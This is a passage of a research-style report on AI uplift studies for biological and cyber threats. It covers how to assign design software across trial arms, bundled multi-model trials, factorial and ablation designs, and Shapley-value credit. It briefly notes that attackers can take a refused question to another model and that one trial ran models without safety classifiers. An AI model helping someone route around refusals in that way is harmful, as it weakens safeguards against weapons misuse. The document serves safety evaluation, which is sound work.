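One way around this is to ask for predictions about completed but unpublished experiments. OpenAI's Bio-Probe, another exploratory evaluation in the GPT-6.2 card, uses 21 private results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Graders need no laboratory, and the model cannot have seen the answers in its training data. But 21 results can detect only large differences in ability, and a model that predicts results well may still be poor at design.

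Anthropic uses a larger test of this type, made with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies. Participants receive RNA sequences, each with a score from an unspecified experiment. They predict the scores of other sequences, then design new ones to score as highly as possible. Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning for biology, who were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Each model had two hours of computing time and eight attempts.

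Claude Mythos 5.1's average prediction score was above the 90th percentile of the human participants. Its best designs passed Anthropic's lower benchmark, the 75th percentile of human scores, but not the higher benchmark, the top human score. The model had no ready-made design tool for the task and had to build its own predictor from the data. Because the task compares a model with people, it cannot measure how much the model would help them. But the result suggests that a trial can withhold every named design tool and still give participants some of the same ability through M.

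### Known agents and novel ones

Whether the software is relevant depends largely on the threat. Anthropic has one threshold for novel weapons, which concerns a well-funded team, and another for known weapons, which concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. It uses the Dyno tasks as evidence only about novel weapons. For known weapons, it relies on virology questions, long planning tasks and the DNA design test that it is retiring.

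Someone trying to produce a known agent does not need to design it. The obstacles are more likely to be materials, practical skill and troubleshooting, and a tool that proposes new proteins helps little with these. Leaving design tools out of such a trial makes it only slightly less realistic and avoids most of the hazards and training. Researchers should still allow software used for routine laboratory work, such as programs for viewing and editing DNA sequences. Design tools matter more when the task is to alter a known agent, though less than when it is to design a new one.

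Developing a novel agent requires designing something that no database contains, so a trial without design tools would omit part of the task. It would also misrepresent the attackers, because a team capable of trying this would probably include people who already use design software. The control arm should therefore have that software too.

Even then, the software addresses only part of the difficulty. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace scarce specialists, mainly because it rarely produced new ideas and showed poor strategic judgment. The two experts who tested GPT-6.2 Astra likewise found it weak at combining known concepts into new threats. A design tool can propose many molecules with a specified property, but the user has to decide which property would be useful. A trial that gives every participant a target and asks only for a good design will not test this ability,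 and may make novel weapons look easier to develop than they are.

### The placement problem

Once researchers have decided to include specialised software, they have to choose which arms receive it. Let S be the software and K the rest of the toolkit. If both arms have S, the trial estimates

Y(K + S + M) − Y(K + S),

which is what M adds for people who already have the software. If only the treatment arm has S, the trial estimates

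Y(K + S + M) − Y(K),

which is the effect of a package.

In the earlier invented example, 5% of people succeeded with web search, 20% with search and specialised software, and 50% with search, software and M. The uplift is 30 percentage points if both arms have the software. It rises to 45 points if only the treatment arm has it, but 15 of those would have come from the software without M. A developer that reported the 45 points as M's uplift would overstate it by half.

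The two designs agree when people cannot use the software without help. Suppose the participants are complete novices, and 5% succeed whether or not they have the software. Y(K + S) then equals Y(K), and both designs give an uplift of 45 points. M makes the software usable for these people, so it is reasonable to say that M adds the full 45 points to what they could already do. But researchers shouldn't assume that participants can't use the software, because giving it to the control arm takes little effort and won't change the result if the assumption is right.

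Giving both arms the software is the safer choice when the tools are public. Testing the model and software as a package is right when they are released together, for instance when a company builds a design tool into its chatbot and nobody can get that tool elsewhere, because the release decision then covers both. But the result is of little use for judging the next release if only one part changes, and it doesn't show whether removing the design tool would be enough to make the product safe. Finding that out requires a factorial design, which includes arms with each part alone.

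Another Dyno task in the Mythos 5.1 card comes close to such a comparison, although without human participants. It concerns a harmless virus that companies use to deliver gene therapies. The model has to predict which of 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's outer shell will assemble correctly. Anthropic ran each model in five conditions:

- with no specialised model and no training data
- with ESM-2, a public model trained on protein sequences
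- with one of three collections of public data, from which it could train its own specialised model

The reference score came from using ESM-2 in a simple way, without any language model. Anthropic considers a language model's capability notable if it can beat that score with no specialised tools, and Mythos 5.1 did. On this task, the general model alone was more useful than basic use of the specialised one.

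A basic application of ESM-2 is a weak baseline, though. A skilled biologist would adapt the tool to the virus, and nobody measured how well such a person would do, with or without Mythos 5.1. The result shows that Mythos 5.1 can replace crude use of a design tool. A trial to assess the threat of novel weapons would have to compare experts who have ESM-2 with experts who have both ESM-2 and Mythos 5.1.

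### Security software

Deciding which arms get specialised software is easier in cybersecurity. Scanners, debuggers and similar programs are mostly free, and attackers use them routinely, so both arms should have them. Grading is easier too, because a practice challenge usually hides a piece of text that participants can find only by breaking in.

In the randomised trial by Aguirre and colleagues, AI models raised completion of the easiest challenge more among novices than among people with technical skills. The skilled participants may have needed less guidance from a model because they already knew how to use standard software, though the gap could also be due to chance.

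*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a realistic 24-hour competition in which participants could use an assistant that offered several open and commercial models. The researchers also ran AI agents on the same challenges. Comparing the results shows whether people with AI do better than agents alone, but not how much AI adds to the participants' usual tools.

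*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared one novice's results on five past challenges with those of competition participants. The novice used CAI, an open-source framework for building AI-driven security tools. Because the study had only one novice, the researchers cannot separate the effect of CAI from individual talent. CAI also packages AI with other software, so even a large trial would need a control arm with ordinary security software to show what the AI contributed.

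## When testers may use several models at once

A bundled treatment gives one arm several models or tools at once, so researchers measure only the combined effect. Zhang et al. and Active Site both ran biology trials of this kind, letting people choose among models from several developers.

### What a bundle measures

Call the set of models on offer B. Comparing people who have B with people who have no models estimates

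Y(K + B) − Y(K),

which is the effect of offering the whole set. Some participants will use one model for everything, others will switch between several and a few will ignore them all. The average includes everyone, so it depends on people's choices as well as on what the models can do.

Suppose a bundle contains three models, called P, Q and R, and each participant settles on one of them.

| Model | Participants who choose it | Gain for those participants | Contribution to the average |
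|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Q | 30% | 20 points | 6 points |
| R | 20% | 40 points | 8 points |

The trial would measure an uplift of 19 points. R alone would add 40 points if it helped everyone as much as it helped the people who chose it, so a bundle can add less than its best model. Withdrawing P could raise the average uplift to 34 points if all its users moved to R. The trial would also measure 19 points if each model added 19, so readers cannot tell from the total which model contributed most.

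Jones and colleagues found in 2024 that people can do more with several models together than with any one alone, so a bundle can also provide more uplift than its best model.

Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when one name covers several treatments. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which includes mothers who soon stop and mothers who continue for months. The effect on a baby's weight depends on what the mothers do after starting, so a result from one group may not apply to another. "Access to AI models" is at least as broad a term. In the invented example, a group that mostly preferred R would gain far more than 19 points from the same bundle.

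Researchers might try to estimate what extra models add by comparing people who used more models with people who used fewer. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) explains why such comparisons can mislead even when researchers assign the treatments at random. Suppose a person who uses two models gets the sum of their gains in the table. A person who uses P and Q gains 30 points, while a person who uses only R gains 40. Using a second model therefore appears to reduce the gain by 10 points, although every model helps. This happens because the person with two models doesn't have R. These mismatched comparisons become more common as the number of models grows. Comparing the whole bundle with no models avoids them.

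### A trial with computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues, mainly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, recruited 57 biology novices in two groups. Ten people, most of whom had studied humanities or social sciences, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each, and stayed in one condition.

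There were eight sets of tasks. Six were questions with time limits of 1.5 to 6 hours each. Another had three coding problems of up to 5 hours, and the last was the virology design task of up to 13 hours.

The treatment group could use o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic and other models. They also had Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes detailed reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 33.5% of all messages, more than any other model, and people used Deep Research on 37.5% of tasks. The control group searched the web with Google's AI answers turned off. The study's platform logged every request to a model, but the researchers could not rule out that some controls used chatbots elsewhere.

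Access to the models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which raised accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%. People with models did better on seven of the eight task sets. The largest gain was on one of the coding problems, where the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. Nobody in either condition scored above zero on another coding problem.

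Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The novices had at least 90 minutes per question while the experts had only 15 to 30, which weakens the comparison.

The headline figure depends heavily on the ten people who answered the questions, because they made almost nine-tenths of all attempts, according to the paper's list of tasks and participants. With that many attempts, the study gives a good picture of how much models helped these ten, but other novices might gain more or less.

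The bundle also changed during the study. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 about halfway through data collection, and the researchers added it because a real attacker could have started using it too. They found no significant effect on the results, but only 11% of participants used it, so this is weak evidence about the model itself. If Claude Opus 4 had raised its users' accuracy by 20 points, the average for everyone with models would have risen by only about 2 points.

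### A trial in a laboratory

Active Site gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had to work out for themselves which methods and materials to use. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

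People in the AI arm could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, switch between models, or use several at once. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. GPT-5 became available on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the trial barely tested Opus 4.1. OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7% of the text generated when participants used AI, Google's for 32.6% and Anthropic's for 25.7%.

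Active Site permitted models from three developers and blocked those from all others, including DeepSeek. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* explains that these three had the best models on relevant biology benchmarks, and that excluding the rest would make the quality of assistance more uniform. The internet arm was barred from using chatbots and AI search answers. Of the 69 people in that arm who answered a survey about breaking this rule, four admitted using AI, none in more than a quarter of sessions. Leaving these four out did not change the conclusions.

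The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants also measured small volumes of liquid as a warm-up task and measured RNA in a later one.

| Task | Internet alone | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
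| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with models and five without. Two more successes in the AI arm would have raised its completion rate to 7.8% and put it ahead. None of the differences in the table was statistically significant, though the difference in growing cells came close (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, that difference was larger (80% against 62.5%) and significant, although the researchers had not corrected for testing several outcomes.

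Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which under the model has a 95% probability of containing the true value, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than one planned in advance. Still, it gives some reason to think that the models of mid-2025 helped these novices a little, and it makes a very large effect unlikely.

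### Why the results differ

The models are unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because both trials offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. But the work was very different. A participant can copy a model's answer to a written question and submit it, while someone with perfect instructions in a laboratory still has to handle the equipment correctly and keep the cells alive. Both arms of Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

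The studies also measured different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues scored each question separately, while Active Site's main outcome required success in three tasks. Requiring all three leaves few successes and makes the result less precise, but it does not necessarily hide a benefit. Suppose models raise the chance of success on each of three independent tasks from 50% to 60%, a ratio of 1.2. The chance of completing all three then rises from 12.5% to 21.6%, a ratio of about 1.7. The lack of a gain in Active Site's main outcome more likely reflects chance and the AI arm's slightly lower success in assembling DNA.

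Zhang and colleagues also tested the same people with and without models, while Active Site used separate groups. Testing the same people largely cancels out differences in ability, but participants can learn something from a model and use it later in a task without one. This would raise the control scores and make the uplift look smaller, so it cannot explain why Zhang and colleagues found the larger effect. Lower effort in the control condition could explain it. Their participants knew when they were working without models, and most of those who answered written questions were paid by the hour, with no reward for good performance. Some may have given up sooner when they had only a search engine. Active Site's participants also knew which group they were in, but nobody in the control group could have learned from a model earlier in the study.

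The trials' results differ less than the published figures suggest, because Active Site reports a ratio of success rates and Zhang and colleagues report a ratio of odds. Active Site's published interval ends at 2.62, just below the 2.63 where Zhang and colleagues' interval starts. If controls answer 5% of questions correctly, however, odds ratios of 2.63 to 6.87 mean that accuracy is about 2.4 to 5.3 times that of controls. The intervals then overlap slightly, although the central estimates, 1.42 and roughly 3.5, are still far apart.

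*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the two trials and concludes that AI is lowering the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. The results fit this conclusion, but the trials differed in their participants, time limits and scoring. A firmer test would give the same people both kinds of task. The article also notes that neither trial covers a novice who designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. In that case, success with written and coding tasks would matter more, because the novice would not need the manual skills that Active Site's participants lacked.

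### What the control groups lacked

Neither control group had an open-weight model, so both trials measured what a set of models adds for someone with internet access but no AI, not what it adds for someone who can already download a capable model.

This matters more for the trial by Zhang and colleagues, where an open-weight model alone might have produced much of the rise in accuracy. In the laboratory, the whole bundle made only a modest difference compared with the internet alone, and it would probably have made even less compared with the internet plus an open-weight model, unless that model had misled people.

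By blocking DeepSeek, Active Site made the AI arm's toolkit more uniform but also removed some of the models an attacker could most rely on having. The trial doesn't show whether novices would have chosen an open-weight model when better-known chatbots were available, or how well they would have done with one.

### The case for bundling

An attacker can take a question that one model refuses to another. A trial that allows only one model prevents this, so it can make that model's refusals look like a stronger barrier than they are. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, nearly 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, but it is unclear how much switching between models contributed.

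Checking one model against another can also improve accuracy, but how much depends on the user. Suppose two models each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. At least one is right 91% of the time, so a user who could always recognise the correct answer when they disagreed would score 91%. Picking at random would give 70%, the same as with one model. Adding a third, equally accurate model and going with the majority would raise the score to 78%, even if the user knew nothing about the subject. Real models make some of the same mistakes, so the gains would be smaller.

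Novices seem to check models' answers, though they often can't settle disagreements between them. Zhang and colleagues found that 83% of participants with access to models tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. These percentages are rough because the researchers used language models to classify participants' written comments, and the same method recorded a model's refusal for 22% of people in the control condition, who were not allowed to use models.

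Bundling also suits questions about society as a whole, where it matters little which company's model provides the help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasters' prediction that a human-caused disease outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift.

There are also practical reasons to let testers use several models. In an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the laboratory trial's authors reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so it is easy to give participants another model once they have joined. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while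 the trial was running. The author considers it more efficient to test several models together, perhaps twice a year, and to run benchmarks on each new model in between. Companies could share the cost, and their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped fund this trial.

### The case against bundling

The main objection to bundling is that no single developer can act on the result. Suppose a bundle of models from three companies raises participants' scores by 20 points. One company's model could add anything from nothing to most of those 20 points beyond what the other two provide. If one company withdraws its model, participants may do just as well with the others.

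Governments and groups of companies can use the combined uplift more easily than a single developer can, by basing every developer's safeguards on it. But this could impose costly safeguards on a developer whose model added almost nothing to the uplift.

A finding of little or no uplift is more useful to an individual developer. If people with every leading model do no better than people with none, any one of those models is less likely to help much. This evidence is limited, though, because a powerful model has little effect on the average if few people choose it. In the invented example, if only 2% of participants had chosen R, it would have added less than one point to the average, despite adding 40 points for each person who used it.

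The timetable that METR's author proposes also depends on developers being able to correct mistakes. If a trial finds that a closed model is more dangerous than expected, the developer can strengthen its safeguards after release. The author accepts that this reasoning fails for releases that developers cannot reverse. A developer that plans to publish a model's parameters therefore needs to know before release how much that model adds, and a bundled trial cannot measure this.

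## Separating one model's contribution with factorial and ablation designs

A bundled trial measures the joint effect of several tools. To find out how much of that effect depends on the tested model M, researchers need more arms in which participants have only some of the tools. The most complete version is a factorial design, which has an arm for every combination of the tools.

*Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the design with a trial of two treatments for preventing growths in the bowel. The trial randomly assigned each patient to receive aspirin, EPA (a fatty acid), both or neither. An uplift study can do the same with M and one other tool, T. If K is the rest of the toolkit, the four arms receive K, K + T, K + M and K + T + M.

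### Terms and formulas

Researchers can describe M's contribution in several ways, using the same four success rates:

- A **simple effect** is what M adds to one particular toolkit. Without T it is Y(K + M) − Y(K), and with T it is Y(K + T + M) − Y(K + T).
- The **main effect** is the average of M's simple effects over all the combinations of other tools in the trial.
- The **interaction** is the amount by which M's effect changes when T is present: [Y(K + T + M) − Y(K + T)] − [Y(K + M) − Y(K)].
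- The **leave-one-out effect** is the fall in performance when researchers remove M from the full toolkit. With only one other tool, it equals M's simple effect with T.
- The **Shapley value** is the average amount that M adds over every order in which researchers could add the tools to K. With two tools there are two orders, M then T or T then M, so it equals the main effect.

### Two models that do the same job

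Suppose T is an open-weight model and a trial produces these invented results.

| Toolkit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Internet alone | 10% |
| Internet and open-weight model | 30% |
| Internet and M | 40% |
| Internet and both models | 45% |

M adds 30 points for people who have only the internet and 15 points for people who also have the open-weight model. The interaction is 15 − 30 = −15 points, which is negative because the models partly substitute for each other. M's Shapley value is (30 + 15) / 2 = 22.5 points.

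The open-weight model adds 20 points without M and 5 points with it, so its Shapley value is 12.5 points. Its share and M's add up to 35 points, the total gain from both models over internet access alone.

### A model that makes software useful

Now suppose that T is specialised software that novices can't operate without help.

| Toolkit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Internet alone | 10% |
| Internet and software | 10% |
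| Internet and M | 20% |
| Internet, software and M | 50% |

M adds 10 points without the software and 40 points with it, so the interaction is +30 points. The software adds nothing for people who lack M but 30 points for people who have it. The Shapley values are 25 points for M and 15 for the software, for a total of 40.

### Which number answers which question

Each of these figures suits a different decision.

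| Question | Open-weight example | Software example |
|---|---|---|
| How much does M help someone who has only the internet? | 30 points | 10 points |
| How much does M help someone who already has the other tool? | 15 points | 40 points |
| How much would removing the other tool hinder people who have M? | 5 points | 30 points |
| How much do both tools add together? | 35 points | 40 points |
| What is M's share if the total has to be divided? | 22.5 points | 25 points |

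A developer deciding whether to release M needs the second row if attackers already have the other tool. If only some do, the answer lies between the first two rows, depending on how many attackers have each toolkit. A government deciding whether to restrict the software needs the third row. The last row could help companies split the cost of a shared safety measure, but it doesn't predict what would happen if anyone released or withdrew a tool.

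When tools interact, none of these figures is the single correct measure of M's contribution. In the open-weight example, the leave-one-out effects are 15 points for M and 5 for the open-weight model, which leaves 15 of the 35 points unassigned. Either model could have produced those 15 points without the other, and no further data would show which model to credit. In the software example, 30 of the 40 points require both tools. Removing either tool loses those 30 points, so the leave-one-out effects (40 and 30) count them twice and add up to 70.

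The Shapley value splits the interaction equally between M and the other tool. M's share is its effect alone plus half the interaction, which is 30 − 7.5 = 22.5 in the open-weight example and 10 + 15 = 25 in the software example. The equal split is a convention about fairness, and someone could reasonably choose another. If the interaction were zero, M would add the same amount with or without the other tool, so the choice of split wouldn't affect its share.

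### Averages and comparisons between arms

Statisticians usually analyse a factorial trial "at the margins", which means comparing everyone who received M with everyone who did not. With equal-sized arms in the open-weight example, 42.5% of people with M succeed and 20% of people without it do, a difference of 22.5 points. This analysis uses every participant to estimate the effect of each tool, so one trial can test two tools with roughly as many people as a trial of one tool would need.

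The saving depends on the tools not interacting. The researchers in the bowel trial assumed that EPA would work equally well with or without aspirin. That can be reasonable for treatments that act through different biological pathways, but two chatbots answer the same questions for the same person. If they interact, the 22.5-point average does not match the effect for people with the open-weight model or for people without it. In *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement*, which adapts a standard checklist for medical trials, Kahan, Hall and colleagues (2023) warn that such an average does not typically reflect how people use treatments in practice.

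The alternative is to analyse the trial "inside the table", by comparing individual arms. The difference between the arm with both models and the arm with only the open-weight model is 15 points. This estimate is valid whether or not the models interact, but it is less precise because it uses only half the participants.

Researchers should choose the analysis before they see the results. Kahan and colleagues advise against testing for an interaction first and comparing individual arms only if the test finds one, because this can bias the result. The 2025 guidance adds that one trial generally cannot do both well, since measuring an interaction takes more participants than measuring a main effect. For an uplift study meant to inform a release decision, comparing arms is usually the better choice.

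The direction of an interaction can also depend on the scale. In the earlier invented example where software alone raised success from 5% to 20%, M's uplift was 15 percentage points without the software (a ratio of 4.0) and 30 points with it (a ratio of 2.5). The interaction was therefore positive in points but negative in ratios. A report that two tools "interact" has to state which scale it uses.

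### Three or more tools

A full factorial design for n tools has 2ⁿ arms, so three tools require 8 arms and six require 64. Here are invented results for a trial of three tools (M, an open-weight model and specialised software) in which all participants also have internet access.

| Other tools | Without M | With M | What M adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Open-weight model | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
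| Software | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Open-weight model and software | 40% | 55% | 15 points |

M's main effect is 17.5 points, the average of the last column, and its leave-one-out effect is 15. The software raises M's contribution by 30 points for people without the open-weight model (from 10 to 40) but by only 10 points for people who have it (from 5 to 15), because the open-weight model can also help them run the software. This is a three-way interaction, in which one tool changes how two others work together. Only a full factorial design can measure all the simple effects and interactions.

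An ablation needs fewer arms than a factorial design. Researchers test the full toolkit, then run one further arm for each tool with that tool removed, so three tools need four arms. In this example, the success rate falls from 55% to 40% without M, to 50% without the open-weight model and to 25% without the software. The drop without M measures how much releasing M would help attackers who already have the other two tools. But the ablation would miss the 40 points that M adds for someone who has the software and no open-weight model. It also has no internet-only arm, so it can't measure the tools' combined effect.

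Ablations are least informative when tools duplicate each other. If two models are equally capable, as in the same-day release case, removing just one may change nothing, even if removing both would halve the success rate.

A fractional factorial design also reduces the number of arms, by running only a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* is the protocol for a trial of five ways to support people with HIV. A full design would have had 32 groups, but the researchers chose 16. Leaving out combinations makes some effects impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call aliasing. In this trial, researchers cannot distinguish the main effect of each component from an interaction among the other four, or each two-way interaction from a three-way one. They accepted this because their theory did not predict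 large interactions among three or four components.

That assumption is riskier with three tools, where half the design has only four arms. One such half has M alone, the open-weight model alone, the software alone and all three together. Researchers would estimate M's main effect by comparing the two arms that have M with the two that don't:

(20% + 55%) / 2 − (20% + 10%) / 2 = 22.5 points.

The true main effect is 17.5. The extra 5 points come from the interaction between the open-weight model and the software, because the only arm that has both also has M.

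This half of the design also prevents researchers in uplift studies from directly measuring what M adds to any toolkit. Every arm has an odd number of tools, so no two arms differ by exactly one tool. The HIV trial's 16 groups have the same property. Fractional designs are therefore better for finding out which of many tools matter than for estimating what one model would add for a particular attacker.

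| Design for three tools | Arms | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle against internet alone | 2 | The joint effect | Each tool's contribution |
| Ablation | 4 | What each tool adds to the other two | Effects in smaller toolkits, interactions and the joint effect |
| Half of a factorial | 4 | Main effects, if the tools do not interact | What M adds to any one toolkit |
| Full factorial | 8 | All of these effects and interactions | Effects of tools outside the trial |

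Researchers can also choose which arms to run. If the release decision concerns attackers who have the open-weight model and the software, the 40% and 55% arms matter most. Adding the internet-only arm would show the combined effect of all three tools. With those three arms, researchers can answer the main policy questions in this example, but they cannot divide the credit among the tools.

Some participants may be unable to use every tool, so researchers might, for example, assign the software only to people who can program. Kahan and colleagues explain that in this partial factorial design, the comparison for each tool should include only people who could have received it. Otherwise the comparison for the software would mix its effect with the effect of being a programmer. Similarly, if a developer releases a model halfway through a trial, researchers should estimate its effect using only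 people randomised after it became available.

### Objections to the Shapley value

With more than two tools, the Shapley value and the main effect usually differ. Let N be the set of n tools under study, S any set of them that excludes M, and |S| the number of tools in S. The Shapley value of M is

φ(M) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [Y(K + S + M) − Y(K + S)].

The sum runs over every possible S. The last bracket is what M adds to that toolkit, and the fraction before it is the proportion of orders in which exactly the tools in S come before M. With three tools, M comes first in a third of the orders, last in another third, and second after each of the other tools in a sixth. In the three-tool example,

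φ(M) = (1/3 × 10) + (1/6 × 5) + (1/6 × 40) + (1/3 × 15) ≈ 15.8 points.

The open-weight model's share is 10.8 points and the software's is 18.3. With M's share, they add up to the 45-point rise from 10% to 55%. The three main effects (17.5, 12.5 and 20 points) add up to 50, so they cannot be shares of that rise.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the method in the early 1950s for games in which players gain by cooperating. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's value as the player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". It is the only way of dividing the whole total that satisfies three conditions:

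- Players who always add the same amount receive equal shares.
- A player who never adds anything receives nothing.
- If two games are added together, each player's share of the combined total is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games.

These properties are useful for dividing responsibility because two equally capable models get equal shares, whichever company tested first, and nobody counts the same success twice.

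The randomness in Shapley's description is a problem for uplift studies because attackers do not choose their toolkits at random. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) makes a related objection to using Shapley values to explain which inputs led a machine-learning system to a prediction. It argues that the values can rank the inputs misleadingly, in part because they count combinations of inputs that should not be allowed. In an uplift study, these correspond to toolkits that no attacker would have. In the open-weight example, 15 of M's 22.5 points come from the comparison with the internet alone. If every relevant attacker has the open-weight model, that comparison applies to none of them, and the Shapley value overstates what M adds by half. In the software example, if every attacker has the software, M adds 40 points, but its Shapley value is only 25.

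The Shapley value can also change when researchers add a tool to the list, even if the new tool makes no difference to what anyone can do. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show this by adding a redundant input to a machine-learning system. The same thing happens if researchers add an exact copy of the open-weight model to the first example. People who have either copy or both still succeed 30% of the time without M and 45% with it. But M now comes before both copies in only a third of the orders, so its share becomes

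(1/3 × 30) + (2/3 × 15) = 20 points.

With four copies of the open-weight model, M's share would be 18 points, and with more copies it would approach 15. M's developer could therefore lower its share by persuading researchers to list several similar open-weight models separately. Listing M as two versions would raise the developer's total to 25 points, 12.5 for each version. In either case, M's simple effects would still be 30 points over the internet and 15 over the open-weight model.

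One response is to count only some of the orders. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal to do this when researchers know that one input causes another. In an uplift study, researchers could count only the orders that put the tools attackers already have before M. M's share in the open-weight example would then be 15 points, however many copies they listed. But this amounts to choosing a current baseline, which brings back the disagreement about baselines that a neutral formula was supposed to avoid. Kumar and colleagues consider the method's sensitivity to such prior knowledge a significant limitation.

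They also object that an average of many comparisons need not match the effect of any action a person could take. In the open-weight example, the average is 22.5 points, but withdrawing M would reduce the success rate by 15 points for people who had both models and by 30 points for people who had only M. Readers may not notice the difference. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which many data scientists misunderstood a popular Shapley-based tool but still used it to judge whether systems were ready for deployment.

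Given these objections, the Shapley value is useful only for questions about dividing a total. Researchers who report a Shapley value should list the tools they included and publish the success rate for every toolkit, so that readers can calculate the simple effects.

### Crediting the parts of an AI agent

Researchers have used Shapley values to study the components of AI agents, which are easier to recombine than the toolkits of human participants. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) applies Shapley values to an agent's modules for planning, reasoning, acting and reflecting on its work, using more than 1,500 test items. *SkillShapley* (2026) applies them to the individual steps in written instructions. It notes that most methods for estimating Shapley values assume that testing a new combination takes few resources, which is not true when an agent must carry out a long task for each test. The difficulty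 is greater in a human trial, where each new combination requires another group of people.

The result also depends on what researchers count as success. *AgentSHAP* (2025) credits each tool according to how much it moves the agent's answer towards the one the agent gives with all its tools. If that answer is wrong, a tool still receives credit for pushing the agent towards it. This may help explain an agent's behaviour, but an uplift study needs to score whether the task succeeded.

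The most complete of these experiments is a full factorial. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components in an agent that answered questions by combining facts from several sources. The agent ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, and Liu scored its answers from 0 to 1. It scored 0.047 with none of the components and 0.210 with all five. In the table below, the first two columns give differences between Liu's published scores, and the third gives Liu's Shapley values.

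| Component | Gain when added to the bare agent | Loss when removed from the full agent | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.237 | +0.183 | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.052 | +0.068 | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.003 | 0.000 | +0.004 |
| Memory | +0.028 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.029 |

Tool use contributes the most by every measure, accounting for about 70% of the total when contributions are summed as absolute values. The results for memory differ by measure, since adding it to the bare agent helped but removing it from the full agent also helped. Structured reasoning improved the score in both comparisons, but adding it to an agent with only tool use lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217. Testing just one of these combinations could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about the others.

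However, much of this variation may be chance. The scores come from a single run of 100 questions. The agent with every component except memory scored 0.254 in that run but averaged only 0.170 over ten runs. None of the largest reversals, in which a component hurt in one combination and helped in another, was individually statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A formula that added up the components' separate effects explained about 92% of the variation among the 32 scores and predicted scores better than a formula with pairwise interactions. The evidence that tool use matters most is much stronger than the evidence about how the other components interact.

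Even the figure for tool use needs careful interpretation, because the component included the command that agents used to submit their answers. Agents without the component lacked both the search tools and the normal way to finish the task. Liu acknowledges that the command may account for part of the effect. An uplift trial would have the same problem if only people with M received a convenient form for writing up their plans.

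A component's effect can also change with the model. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the smaller Llama model's score by 0.072 but raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter version by the same amount. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, tool use alone scored 0.396 and all five components scored 0.398, so the other four added almost nothing. Researchers therefore can't assume that the results of ablating one model's tools will hold for its successor. They could use automated runs to choose which combinations to test with people, but people may use the tools differently than an agent does.

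### Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial

In April 2026, Anthropic published the results of a trial with some of the arms of a factorial design. The participants were biologists with PhD-level training but no background in biological weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders scored each protocol by how many of 18 critical failures it contained, so lower scores are better. Any one of these failures would make the whole procedure fail.

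| Arm | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with the internet only | 6 | No figure in the text |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
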